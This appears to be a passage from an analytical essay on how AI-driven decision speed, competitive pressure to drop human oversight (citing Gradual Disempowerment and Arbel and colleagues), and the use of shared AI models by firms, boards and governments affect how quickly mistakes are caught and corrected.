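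Even at Knight, the damage happened faster than the correction. According to the SEC's order, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff noticed the trouble but mistook its cause. They blamed the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old program there too.

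AI systems could bring something like this speed to ordinary business decisions, while financial reports and elections stay on their current schedules. If a purchasing error begins at a random point in a quarter, the quarter ends about 45 days later on average, and the report comes out about 40 days after that. Before shareholders see any figures, the error would affect about 850 purchases if a department makes ten a day, or 85,000 if an AI system makes 1,000 a day. A ministry that uses AI to decide benefit claims could repeat one mistake in millions of cases between elections.

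Faster decisions help anyone who examines the decisions themselves. The examiner in the earlier example needed about 200 close decisions to detect a biased advisor. That would take 20 years at a firm that faces ten such decisions a year, but an examiner could find the pattern within a day if the firm's AI system makes 200 a day.

### Pressure to hand over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will prevent firms from keeping people in charge of the most important decisions, even if the firms would accept the delay. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, a company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. Firms will also stop training people for work that AI may soon do, which leaves fewer people able to check the AI's work. On this account, market discipline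 causes the problem by removing the cautious firms.

A firm has good reason to keep oversight that saves it money. The danger is that it will drop oversight that mainly protects other people. Suppose a reviewer costs a firm £2 million a year and prevents £1.5 million of losses to the firm and £5 million of harm to outsiders. A firm that looks only at profit will drop her, and if it doesn't, a rival with lower costs may take its customers. If courts made the firm pay for half of the harm to outsiders, she would save it £4 million a year and it would keep her. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore strongest where the law makes firms pay least for harming others, and they expect the law to lag behind.

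The evidence on badly run firms suggests that the pressure may also be slower than they think. Competition did not force the Indian mills to adopt better practices, and a small advantage in growth can take centuries to transform an industry. Spending on AI is very uneven so far. According to Kharazian, the median firm among Ramp's customers spends $16.32 per employee a month, while a typical firm in the top 1% spends $10,200. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending he can assign to a department, so most of that money still goes on writing software rather than running companies. But firms can also delegate because they see others doing it, and imitation spreads practices much faster than growth and bankruptcy do.

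Arbel and colleagues address the broader fear that AI-run companies will end up with most of the economy. They argue that AI will earn a great deal of money under any legal system, but that a government can tax a registered A-corp and share out the proceeds. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries, or make developers train their models differently so that the models don't all share the same goals. Arbel and colleagues assume that elections will keep working. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing politics, and a state funded by taxes on AI needs its citizens less.

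### The same advisors in government

Politicians have begun to consult the same models as businesses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. A month later, Albania gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system built on OpenAI's technology, and said it would oversee public contracts. The United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of its federal bodies and state companies.

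Company boards are also starting to use AI. IHC, a large Abu Dhabi investment company, gave an AI system a seat as a non-voting observer in 2024, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave one a vote in 2025. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, so an AI can advise a board there but not join it. Kharazian reports modest growth in AI spending by executive teams since the summer of 2026. These cases and figures show that leaders use AI, but they don't measure how often leaders follow its suggestions.

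Shared models could narrow firms' lead over governments in correcting mistakes. Much of that lead comes from many firms trying different things, so that when one makes a mistake, others can profit by doing better. Ten firms that follow one model have less of this variety and are more like ten offices of a single government. They would still be faster than a government to drop advice that soon loses money.

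Governments may have the advantage over firms when someone needs to see what an AI advised. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. A journalist would have no such right to read a chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT.
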